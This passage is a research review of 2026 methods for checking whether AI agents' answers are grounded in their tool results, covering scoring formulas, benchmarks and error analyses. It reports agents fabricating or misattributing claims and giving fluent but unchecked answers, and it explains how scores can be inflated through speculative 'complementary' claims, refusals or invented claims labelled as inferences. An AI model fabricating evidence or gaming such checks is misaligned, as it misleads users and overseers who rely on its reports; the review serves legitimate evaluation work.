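GSAR itself gives claims different weights. Kamelhar designed it for groups of agents that investigate faults in computer systems. A model judge sorts each claim as grounded ($G$), ungrounded ($U$), contradicted ($X$) or complementary ($K$). A complementary claim offers another perspective that neither repeats nor conflicts with the grounded claims. The judge also labels the type of evidence behind each claim, which determines its weight. A direct match with a tool result has a weight of 1, for example, and an inference has a weight of 0.60. If $W$ is the total weight of the claims in a group, the score is

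$$S = \frac{W(G) + W(K)}{W(G) + W(U) + \rho\, W(X) + W(K)}.$$

The contradiction penalty, $\rho$, defaults to 0.5. A report goes to the user if it scores at least 0.80. If it scores between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites it from the same evidence. If it scores below 0.65, the agents investigate again.

In the headcount example, suppose the judge gives the two copied claims a weight of 1 and treats the other three as inferences. If it accepts the calculation as grounded, the score is

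$$S = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.6}{1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6} \approx 0.68,$$

and a model would rewrite the answer. If it doesn't accept the calculation, the score drops to 0.53 and the agents would start a new investigation. Both scores are higher than the unweighted 3/5 and 2/5, because the unsupported claims also have low weights. An invented claim therefore costs less if the judge labels it an inference.

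With any $\rho$ below 1, a contradicted claim lowers the score less than an ungrounded one. Suppose the directory had shown that most of the new staff work in engineering. The claim about sales would then be contradicted, and its weight in the denominator would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The score would rise from 0.68 to 0.74, even though the answer would now conflict with the evidence. Kamelhar presents the penalty as a safeguard and shows that scores rise with every judge when $\rho$ is 0, but that rise follows directly from the formula.

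Complementary claims can also inflate the score. Kamelhar gives an example of a report with two grounded claims about an overloaded server, one unsupported guess about a background job and one contradicted claim that the overload was brief. The report adds that "a region-wide networking event is also plausible". The judge counts this as complementary, with a weight of 0.85, and the report scores 0.757. If the suggestion counted as ungrounded, the score would be

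$$\frac{1.95}{3.70} \approx 0.53.$$

The definition of a complementary claim doesn't require a tool result to support it, so an agent could gain credit by adding harmless speculation.

This happened in a test on 200 FEVER claims with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. GSAR accepted 100 of them, but only 18 when complementary claims counted as ungrounded. Kamelhar takes the difference as evidence for the extra category. However, FEVER's annotators had found too little evidence for some of the claims, and the judge labelled 44% of these as complementary when they should have counted as ungrounded. In a later test with the same judge on 1,000 single claims, removing the category lowered the acceptance rate by only 2.1 percentage points, compared with 41 in the earlier test.

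Kamelhar also compared GSAR's scores with grades from Opus 4.7 acting as an outside grader. On single claims, the rank correlation was 0.53 or 0.25, depending on the grader's instructions. On summaries that deliberately mixed supported and overconfident statements, it was about −0.25, but with only 50 summaries, the true correlation could be close to zero. One reason for the negative result was that the original judge, GPT-5.4, often counted a statement as grounded when it said that the sources didn't mention something, which gave high scores to summaries that also contained fabrications. No human graded either set. All of these tests used FEVER claims or summaries based on them, so they don't show how well the score works on real agent runs.

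The choice of judge also has a large effect. On 200 summaries written to the same instructions, GSAR accepted 135 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and only 24 with Opus 4.7. Scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable, even when they are computed with the same formula.

### Matching names and numbers

A fixed rule avoids this dependence on a judge. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a language for writing rules about agent runs. LTL stands for linear temporal logic, a formal way to describe the order of events, and a typical rule is that the agent must search before it answers. The grounding rule requires every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in a tool result. If $E(\cdot)$ is the set of such items in a text, $y$ is the answer and $o_1, \dots, o_T$ are the tool results, the rule is

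$$E(y) \subseteq E(o_1) \cup \dots \cup E(o_T).$$

In the headcount example, 4,120 and 4,000 appear in the tool results, but 3% and 1987 do not, so the answer fails. The claim about sales can't fail this rule because it contains no identifier, file path or number. If the agent removed the growth rate and the founding year, the answer would pass with the invented sales claim still in it.

Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on 160 questions about public Python projects, such as where a project defines a certain function. They used three open-weight models that could list directories and read files. They ran each model once with a default prompt and once with a strict prompt, which told it to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. The table shows how each share changed from the default prompt to the strict one.

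| Model | Correct, grounded | Correct, not grounded | Incorrect, grounded | Incorrect, not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% → 4.1% | 7.5% → 3.8% | 48.4% → 50.6% | 40.6% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% → 0.3% | 49.7% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 3.4% | 50.3% → 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% → 3.4% | 48.8% → 44.7% | 1.6% → 9.7% | 49.7% → 42.2% |

Hardly any answers were both correct and grounded. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models often remembered the code from training. With the default prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular projects to 24% for the least popular, which fits that explanation, though popular projects may also differ in size and complexity. The rule may reject some supported answers. For example, an agent could piece together a file path from several directory listings, none of which contains the whole path.

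The strict prompt made more answers pass, but for the two larger models most of the extra passes were refusals. A refusal contains no names or numbers to check, so it always passes. Anyone who uses this kind of rule should count refusals separately.

The rule agreed with a model judge that read the full record in 77.6% of runs. This overstates how well they match, because both usually returned the same verdict, "not grounded". The rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with these rates would agree in

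$$0.209 \times 0.064 + 0.791 \times 0.936 \approx 75.4\%$$

of runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement and equals 1 when two checkers always agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09.$$

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary for grounding, but not sufficient. Their figures don't support this. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the rule, the judge and the rule would have agreed in 85.5% of runs. They agreed in 77.6%, which implies that about 60% of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. Some of these may have been valid inferences that the rule doesn't detect, and others may have been errors by the judge.

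### Measuring word overlap

Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use word overlap to choose between several attempts at the same question. An agent attempts each question eight times, and each attempt votes for its own answer. The weight of the vote is the share of words in the answer that also appear in the best-matching document from that attempt. With $T(\cdot)$ for the set of words in a text, $y$ for the wording of the answer and $d$ for a retrieved document, the weight is

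$$w = \max_d \frac{|T(y) \cap T(d)|}{|T(y)|}.$$

The wording matters here, because $y$ includes the sentences around the answer but not the model's private reasoning.

In the headcount example, suppose for simplicity that only five distinctive items count: 4,120, 4,000, 3%, 1987 and "sales". Each of the two directory replies contains one of them, so the score is 1/5, although the replies together support at least two claims. If a single reply had contained both headcounts, the score would be 2/5. If that reply had also listed the company's departments, the word "sales" would raise the score to 3/5 without supporting the invented claim.

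Kook and colleagues measured how well overlap separates correct runs from wrong ones using the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve shows how many correct runs pass a threshold, and how many wrong ones, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct run has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

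An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On BrowseComp-Plus, overlap had an AUC of 0.908 for Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open-weight search agent, so it would rank a correct run above a wrong one in about 91% of pairs. A measure of confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, reached 0.837. Kook and colleagues sorted runs by whether the answer was correct, not by whether the tool results supported it, so the 91% is not the share of ungrounded answers that overlap detects.

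The confidence measure did worse partly because the model assigns high probability to words it copies from a document in its context, even if they are the wrong words for the question. Kook and colleagues found that 93% of the content words in a typical run appeared somewhere in its retrieved documents, so wrong answers often received confidence scores as high as those of right ones.

Overlap in rare items differed most between correct and wrong runs. For numbers and codes, the average overlap was 0.145 higher in correct runs than in wrong ones, compared with 0.092 higher for capitalised names and 0.010 higher for common words. This supports AgentLTL's focus on names and numbers, although Kook and colleagues didn't test its rule.

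Weighting votes by overlap gave 71.1% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 65.7% for weighting by confidence and 62.0% for equal weights. The gain was largest when only one or two of the eight attempts were right. On those 122 questions, overlap voting picked the right answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 49.2% for confidence voting. Across four benchmarks and five open-weight models, overlap voting did at least as well as the other two methods in all 20 combinations, though some of the differences were tiny.

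However, the overlap score doesn't test whether an answer is grounded in its own run. When Kook and colleagues compared each answer with documents from another attempt at the same question, the gap in scores between correct and wrong runs stayed at 0.080. It fell to 0.025 with documents from other questions. The score therefore depends on whether the answer fits documents about the question, whether or not that run retrieved them. An agent that answered from memory could score high if other attempts had found the right pages.

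The method picked the right answer on 590 of the 616 questions where at least one attempt was correct. In 24 of the 26 failures, an agent had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Overlap is also less useful when the answer is very short. When agents had to answer with just a name, the overlap score mostly showed whether that name appeared in a document, and voting with it did no better than voting with confidence.

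### Judging an answer without the record

A judge that doesn't see the tool record can grade only how plausible an answer sounds. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from a simulated company. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say whether someone had created a certain page in the company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. It answered that no such page existed and gave a fluent explanation that cited a meeting and a different page. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it.

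Flynt showed the question and the answer to two model judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90, and its written assessment called the reasoning "tight and well-structured" and said the agent had checked all the wiki activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored the answer 0.85. GroundEval, which compares the agent's tool calls with a list of places it should have searched, produced a score of 0.273. The list had eleven entries, so this score may mean the agent opened three of them ($3/11 \approx 0.273$), but the paper also says that the agent covered none of the list.

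GroundEval combines the answer's score $S_a$ with the record's score $S_t$ and lowers the total if the agent used forbidden sources:

$$S = (w_a S_a + w_t S_t)(1 - v)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the rate of such violations. For questions about whether something is missing, the weights are $w_a = 0.3$ and $w_t = 0.7$. The wrong answer scored 0 and there were no violations, so the combined score was $0.7 \times 0.273 \approx 0.19$. The paper's abstract compares the judges' scores with 0.000, which is the score for the answer alone.

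The comparison was unfair to the judges because they had neither the tool record nor the correct answer. A judge with the record might have noticed that the agent never opened the page. One case can't show how often judges make this mistake, but it shows why a checker needs the tool record and not just the agent's description of what it searched.

Claims that something doesn't exist are also difficult for methods that look for supporting text, because usually no document states that a record is missing. The evidence has to come from searching the places where the record would be. If the search isn't checked, a model can score well by guessing. On 39 questions about whether a record existed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.487 without tools and 0.359 with them.

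GroundEval can also reject evidence that supports a claim if the agent wasn't supposed to use it. For example, if the question is what an employee could have known on 5 March, a report from 12 March is not valid evidence, even if it contains the answer. These checks are repeatable, but someone has to specify the dates, permissions and required searches for each task. GroundEval drafts these requirements from an observed run and a human reviews them, so the checks can still miss a source that was absent from the run and that the reviewer overlooked.

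### Support from a source about something else

A document can be true and support the agent's claim but still answer a different question from the one asked. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to name the official winner of Best Picture. The agent found an accurate page about the film that the presenters had first announced by mistake, and gave that film as the answer.

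The same could happen in the headcount example if the user had asked about a British subsidiary and the directory's figure of 4,120 covered the whole group. The number appears in the tool result, so it would pass AgentLTL's rule and add to the word overlap. A model judge that checks only the sentence "The company employs 4,120 people" would probably accept it too. To catch the mistake, the checker has to add the conditions from the user's question to the claim before looking for support. The claim would then read "The British subsidiary employs 4,120 people", which the directory doesn't support.

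To measure how often agents make this mistake, Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and changed a detail in each question so that its correct answer changed. They then asked the agents the original questions, with documents that correctly answered the altered versions added to the material the agents could search. Each agent ran three times with the added documents and three times without them.

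Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi-DeepResearch had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on xBench-DeepSearch. Depending on the combination, agents gave the answer to the altered question in 5.0% to 36.3% of runs. Some agents might have misread the original question in the same way without the new documents, so the drop in accuracy is the safer measure of harm.

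The added documents didn't always make performance worse. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, and in at least one run it used the answer to the altered question as a clue for further searching. A checker shouldn't reject a document just because it is about a related question, since the agent may have used it correctly as an intermediate step.

Part of the difference between models came from whether they opened the added documents. In 100 runs each on xBench-DeepSearch, the search results for both Tongyi-DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash always included extracts from these documents. Tongyi-DeepResearch opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in two.

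Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-5 Mini to keep the conditions of the original question in mind and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports. This lowered the share of runs in which it gave the answer to the altered question from 20.7% to 14.3%. However, its accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the model probably gave a different wrong answer in many of the runs where it avoided the planted one.

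### What each method misses

The methods differ most in how they handle paraphrase and calculation. If the agent writes "just over four thousand" instead of 4,120, a model judge will normally detect the match, but a rule that compares exact numbers can't.

| Method | Paraphrase | Correct calculation | Source for a different question | Evidence left out of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | Usually recognised | Depends on the definition and the judge | Missed unless the judge checks the question's conditions | Missed |
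| GSAR | Usually recognised | Can count at a lower weight | Missed unless the judge checks the question's conditions | Not part of the score |
| AgentLTL's grounding rule | Rewritten numbers fail | Fails if the result is a new number | Missed | Missed |
| Word overlap | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Missed | Missed |
| GroundEval | Depends on the expected answer format | Depends on the expected answer | Detects forbidden sources, but may miss irrelevant ones | Detects required sources the agent never opened |

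Evidence left out of the answer is a problem for every score that starts from the agent's own claims. Suppose the directory had noted that the 4,120 employees include 600 short-term contractors, and the agent didn't mention this. Its claim would still match the tool result, but the user would get a misleading picture of the company. Detecting this requires a second score:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant facts in the tool results that the answer includes}}{\text{all relevant facts in the tool results}}.$$

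Someone has to decide which facts are relevant, preferably before seeing the answer. GroundEval partly does this by listing the sources an agent must open, but an agent can open a source and still leave its most important fact out of its answer.

None of these scores measure whether the agent settled on its answer before it found the support. The transcript may show this, for instance if 4,120 appears in the agent's reasoning before the first tool call. Otherwise, finding out requires an influence experiment. The order matters most when the agent's memory is wrong, because an agent that looks only for confirmation may find an old page with the same wrong number, stop searching and receive a perfect support score.

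## How are ungrounded steps found inside a long run?

Researchers find ungrounded steps by splitting a run into individual plans, searches and claims and checking each one against what the agent had seen. This works better than asking a model to read the whole run and say where it went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best models named the step responsible for a wrong answer less than half the time.

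A score for the final answer can miss ungrounded steps in two ways. An unsupported claim early in the run can misdirect every later search, so the answer matches the search results even though the searches were about the wrong thing. An agent can also correct an early error before it answers, so the error doesn't affect the score.

### A run that goes wrong at the first step

In an invented example, a user asks where the company that bought the software maker Norvel is based and how many people the buyer employs.

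| Turn | Agent's reasoning | Tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halden Systems bought Norvel, so I need Halden's location. | Search for Halden's headquarters | Halden is based in Oslo. |
| 2 | The buyer is based in Oslo. Now I need its headcount. | Search for Halden's headcount | Halden employs 2,300 people. |
| 3 | I should check that this figure is current. | Open Halden's annual report | Halden had 2,300 employees at the end of the year. |

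The agent answers that Halden, which bought Norvel, is based in Oslo and employs 2,300 people. Each step is consistent with the one before it, and every tool result is accurate. But no tool result shows that Halden bought Norvel. The agent took that claim from memory, and if it is false, the whole answer is wrong.

A claim-by-claim check of the answer gives a score of 2/3, because the tool results support two of its three claims, the location and the headcount. The score doesn't show that these two claims are useless if the third is false.

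The agent could also have recovered. Suppose the annual report listed Halden's acquisitions and Norvel wasn't among them. The agent might then have searched for the real buyer and given a fully supported answer. Its score would be perfect, even though it had spent three turns on the wrong company.

### Checking every plan and claim

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked whole runs by six deep-research agents, which search the web at length and then write a report. Five are commercial products and one is an open-source system from Salesforce. Most of the commercial products don't provide structured logs, so the researchers reconstructed the runs from the providers' web pages. The reconstructions omit any reasoning or search that a provider hides. Grok's page shows no plans, so the researchers did not score its planning.

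A language model first splits the user's question into separate requirements, each plan into single actions, and each summary, including the final report, into single claims. The checking program then compares each claim in the final report with the documents it cites. If they don't support the claim, the program searches everything else the agent retrieved. It labels the claim misattributed if it finds support there and fabricated if it doesn't. A misattributed claim is still grounded in the sense used here, because some tool result supports it.

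For claims the agent makes during the run, the program searches all retrieved documents from the start. If it finds no support, it compares the claim with earlier supported claims, since an agent may reasonably draw conclusions from what it has already found. This second check also accepts common knowledge, so some claims the agent makes from memory can pass.

To check the plans, a model judge reads each action alongside the question, the earlier actions and the relevant findings. It marks an action as off target if it departs from what the user asked. It marks an action as propagated if it looks sensible by itself but builds on an earlier unsupported claim, as the later searches about Halden do. The propagation score is

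$$H_P = \frac{\text{actions built on an earlier unsupported claim}}{\text{all actions}}.$$

Zhan and colleagues also measure evidence that the agent retrieved but left unused, which scores based only on an answer's claims miss. Their program groups similar passages into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the question. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supported a claim. Each ignored cluster $c$ adds a penalty of

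$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},$$

where $S_c$ is the number of passages in it, $R_c$ is its rank (1 for the most relevant) and $N_c$ is the number of less relevant clusters that the agent did use. The program divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible total, so 0 is the best score and 1 the worst.

| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Evidence left unused (0 to 1) | Actions off target | Requirements neglected | Actions propagated |
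|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No agent did best on every measure. OpenAI's agent neglected the fewest requirements but fabricated more claims than any except Grok. Salesforce's agent left the least evidence unused, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it misattributed about a fifth of its claims. Fabricated and misattributed claims together made up 22 to 23% of all claims for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen.

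Error rates are probably lower in ordinary use than on these 100 questions, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 on which two other agents had made many errors and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

They also conclude that agents prefer information that appears repeatedly. Among the most relevant clusters, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. But some of this gap arises because a cluster counts as used if any of its passages is used. If every passage had a 10% chance of being used, an agent with no preference for repetition would still ignore 90% of single-passage clusters and only 73% of clusters with three passages.

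### Errors that spread and errors that get repaired

Only 0.2 to 1.8% of the agents' actions built on an earlier unsupported claim, yet Zhan and colleagues name error propagation as a main cause of failure. They base this conclusion on a second analysis, which links errors into chains. It covers only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other products don't display enough of their intermediate steps. The analysis links two unsupported claims if the earlier one implies the later one, so a false claim that the agent merely repeats in its report can count as propagation.

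For Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. This sounds like evidence that early errors are especially harmful, but the start of a chain always comes before the rest of it. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would be in the first third with a probability of

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56\%.$$

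The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the early claim caused the later errors. A stronger test would be to correct the early claim, rerun the agent from there and see whether the later errors disappear, much like the experiments that deleted search results.

Better evidence about repair comes from coding agents. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied 4,398 runs by SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix faults in software. They looked for tool calls that assumed something false, such as a file that didn't exist or a function that a module didn't contain. They call this "hallucinated tool use", although in most cases the tool was real. Such calls occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones, where a score for the outcome would hide them.

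Failed runs were also longer, averaging about 30 actions compared with 16 in successful runs, so they had more opportunities for error. The difference is smaller per tool call: 8.2% of calls were faulty in failed runs and 6.2% in successful runs.

Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 cases in which they could identify what the agent had been trying to reach. In about 70% of them, the agent eventually carried out the intended command correctly, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30%, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 steps, and failed the task. Some of the faulty calls may have been reasonable guesses, since trying to open a file is an easy way to check whether it exists.

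These repair rates probably don't apply to research agents. When an agent tries to access a missing file, it gets an error message that shows its assumption was wrong. But when it searches for the wrong company, it gets accurate information about that company, which may contain no sign of the mistake.

### Naming the responsible step

When an agent's answer is wrong, a developer usually wants to know which step to fix. Liu and colleagues built a test of this from 693 runs by seven agent programs, averaging 7.6 steps; 443 of the runs ended in a wrong answer. The tasks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and software tool use. The model under test has to decide whether a run went wrong, name the responsible step and explain the error.

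The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. If $\tau$ is a run with a wrong answer and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run that results from correcting step $t$ and continuing from there, the responsible step is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the answer of } \tau^{(t)} \text{ is correct}\}.$$

In the Norvel example, this is step 1 if Halden wasn't the buyer. The annotators applied the definition by reading each run and tracing errors backwards, using solutions written by language models as a guide, so their labels are judgments about what a correction would have done. The test also checks correctness, not grounding, so an answer from memory that happens to be right counts as free of error.

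The annotators sorted the errors into five categories with 14 subtypes. The table shows how often three of the 13 tested models named the right step, and the average for the five commercial models.

| Category | Example | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that starts from a false fact | 25.4% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | A search that doesn't fit the question | 45.1% | 26.8% | 30.5% | 34.6% |
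| Reasoning | A wrong calculation | 64.4% | 57.6% | 44.9% | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | A wrong message from the user | 50.7% | 39.7% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Tool use | A wrong argument or a missing call | 14.6% | 4.9% | 19.4% | 11.6% |
| All errors | | 41.1% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 35.7% |

Random guessing would score 8.7% overall and 7.2% on tool-use errors, where GPT-5 scored lower. The 11.6% tool-use figure in the paper's abstract is the average of the five commercial models, though it appears right after the best model's overall score. The eight open-weight models averaged 6.3% on tool-use errors and 10.9% overall.

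Human annotators agreed on the responsible step in 85.4% of the tool-use tasks, more often than in any other type of task, so vague labels don't explain the poor results on tool use. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble keeping track of how each call changes the environment. A wrong argument in a call may also be harder to notice than a false statement, because the call can still look correct.

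Accuracy also fell as runs got longer. GPT-5 named the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Reading a run one step at a time and stopping at the first error raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens.

The benchmark is harder than an ordinary sample of runs because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four model judges fully agreed. The models they then tested included all four judges. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

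### Following the evidence to the answer

Language-model agents can make a hundred searches for one question, and many of those searches contribute nothing to the answer. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the useful searches from the rest by drawing a graph of each run. The graph has a node for the question, one for each search, one for the model's memory and one for the answer. A link from one search to a later one means that the later search used something from the earlier one's results.

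A program first extracts the searches and their results. A language model then decides, one search at a time, which earlier results supplied the search's content. If several results contained the same fact, the program keeps only enough links to explain the search. It then divides the answer into names, dates, numbers and similar items, and traces each one the same way.

If part of a search or answer appears neither in the question nor in any earlier result, the program links it to the model's memory of training. In the Norvel run, the name "Halden" in the first search has no visible source, so the program links that search to memory. The method can both overcount and undercount memory. Under Sang and colleagues' rules, a year that an agent worked out by arithmetic counts as memory. If the model remembers a fact and also retrieves it, the program attributes it to retrieval.

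The researchers use the graph to compute three diagnostics, which depend on the type of question. In a sequential question, the agent must find one thing before it can look for the next, such as the buyer and then its headquarters. In a parallel question, it can check each condition separately.

| Diagnostic | Sequential question | Parallel question |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the evidence | Share of the links leading to the answer that lie on the longest path | Share of those links that go straight to the answer |
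| Use of the question's conditions | Share of conditions that searches on the longest path address | Share of conditions that searches directly supporting the answer address |
| Reliance on memory | Whether any part of the answer comes from memory | How often the directly supporting searches use unsourced information |

The second diagnostic would flag the Norvel run because no search checks whether the company bought Norvel. The third might miss it if the agent answered only "Oslo, 2,300 people", because both parts of that answer would have a retrieved source, and the agent would have used the link from memory only to make its first search.

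Sang and colleagues computed the diagnostics for 1,350 runs by five agents and combined them into one score per run. The score separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, depending on the benchmark and question type. At a fixed threshold, it classified 77.6% of the runs correctly, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.2 reading the full record.

On the sequential questions from BrowseComp, the share of conditions addressed along the longest path to the answer had an AUC of 0.764, while the share addressed by any search in the run had an AUC of 0.459, slightly worse than chance. An agent that can't find the answer may keep trying new combinations of the conditions, so a failed run can eventually mention all of them in searches that don't lead to the answer. A condition on the path to the answer is more likely to have helped rule out wrong candidates.

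Location also mattered for information drawn from memory. When the researchers counted unsourced information anywhere in the run, not only where it supported the answer, the AUC of the combined score fell from 0.840 to 0.777 on one set of parallel questions and from 0.856 to 0.769 on another.

An orderly run can still reach the wrong answer. Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which the score and the outcome disagreed, and 68 had a high score but a wrong answer. In one, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic, and kept collecting facts about them even though some results contradicted the question. The run scored well because its searches used the question's conditions in a coherent chain. The other 32 runs had low scores but correct answers. In some of these the agent searched far more than necessary, and in a smaller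 group it answered from memory.

### Evidence the agent never saw

Sometimes the error is a check that the agent skipped, so there is no faulty step to find. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for skipped checks in agents that operate live websites through screenshots. For each of 220 tasks in English and Korean, people listed in advance what an agent would have to see to justify an answer. For example, if a user wants compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent has to see how large the item is and that it can serve as a bed. The agent can recommend any item and take any route through the site.

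The benchmark reports three success rates, each stricter than the last. The table pools the tasks in both languages.

| Agent | Task appears done | Required evidence also seen | Main claims also supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 83.2% | 70.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude | 75.9% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT | 60.9% | 49.5% | 35.0% |

Gemini's agent appeared to succeed without seeing the required evidence in 12.7% of the tasks. In another 21.8%, it saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed. Claude's agent more often skipped the evidence (29.1%). One agent reported what the health website WebMD says about burnout, although it had reached only a page of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout".

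Some of these unsupported answers may be true, but many of the tasks concern prices, availability or a product's appearance, which a model can't confirm from memory. Longer runs weren't consistently better grounded. On the Korean tasks, Gemini's agent averaged 18.9 steps when it appeared to succeed and 15.9 when its answer was also fully supported.

### Checking a step before it takes effect

An environment with a definite state allows a check before the agent acts. Shan and colleagues built a detector that extracts the assumptions behind a coding agent's tool call and tests them without running the call. If the agent wants to run a script called reproduce.py, the detector looks for that file in the current folder. With $\phi(a)$ for the assumptions behind action $a$ and $s$ for the current state of the workspace, it issues a warning if the set

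$$H(a, s) = \{p \in \phi(a) : p \text{ is false in } s\}$$

contains anything. This tests whether an assumption is true, not whether it is grounded. A lucky guess about a file the agent has never seen passes.

On 2,508 tool calls from failed runs, the detector flagged 72.2% of the faulty calls, and 94.0% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.604 for the best of three model judges. The judges received only a condensed description of the workspace, so some of the detector's advantage comes from its direct access to the files.

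The warnings may be less reliable in everyday use. More than half of the calls in this test were faulty, compared with about 8% in the researchers' earlier sample. The detector also wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 calls that were not faulty. If it raised false alarms at the same rate when only 8% of calls were faulty, almost half of its warnings would be false. But those 1,107 calls came from a search for error messages, so ordinary calls may cause fewer false alarms. In a live trial on 79 tasks, the warnings cut the agents' running time by 15.8% and their token use by 11.8% without reducing the number of tasks they solved.

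### Human agreement, judge error and cost

The error rates of these methods aren't directly comparable, because each method answers a different question.

| Study | Agreement between human annotators | Automatic check against human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | κ = 0.83 on units from 20 runs | 95.2% and 87.3% correct on two fact-checking benchmarks | 25 to 50 person-hours for one manual pass over 20 runs |
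| Liu and colleagues | 77.9% on the responsible step | 41.1% correct, or 42.7% one step at a time | About 7,400 or 25,500 tokens per run with GPT-5 |
| Sang and colleagues | 98% on the type of question | F1 of 0.86 for all links, 0.76 for links from memory | $0.94 to $1.88 per run |
| Nam and colleagues | 96% on the required evidence | 91.3% correct (κ = 0.86) | A model has to process the screenshots of every run |
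| Shan and colleagues | κ = 0.87 on the type of false assumption | Precision 0.94, recall 0.72 | 1.5 milliseconds per call (median), no tokens |

Some of the favourable results have limits. Zhan and colleagues revised their checker three times in response to the manual audit, and the share of units with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4%. They seem to have used the same 20 runs each time, so the error rate on new runs could be higher. In Nam and colleagues' study, three reviewers confirmed that the evidence was missing in 25 of the 27 Gemini runs the judge flagged, but this doesn't show how many such runs the judge missed.

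Model judges did much better when researchers broke a run into pieces for them. When Sang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to draw the whole graph at once, it missed most of the links and scored an F1 of 0.07, while the staged method scored about 0.87 on the same runs. Nam and colleagues' judge agreed with humans 89 to 97% of the time when a model first wrote down the evidence in each screenshot, and 58 to 72% of the time when the judge worked from the images. The judge still had no access to details that the first model left out of its notes. An agent can lose details in the same way if it doesn't copy them from a tool result.
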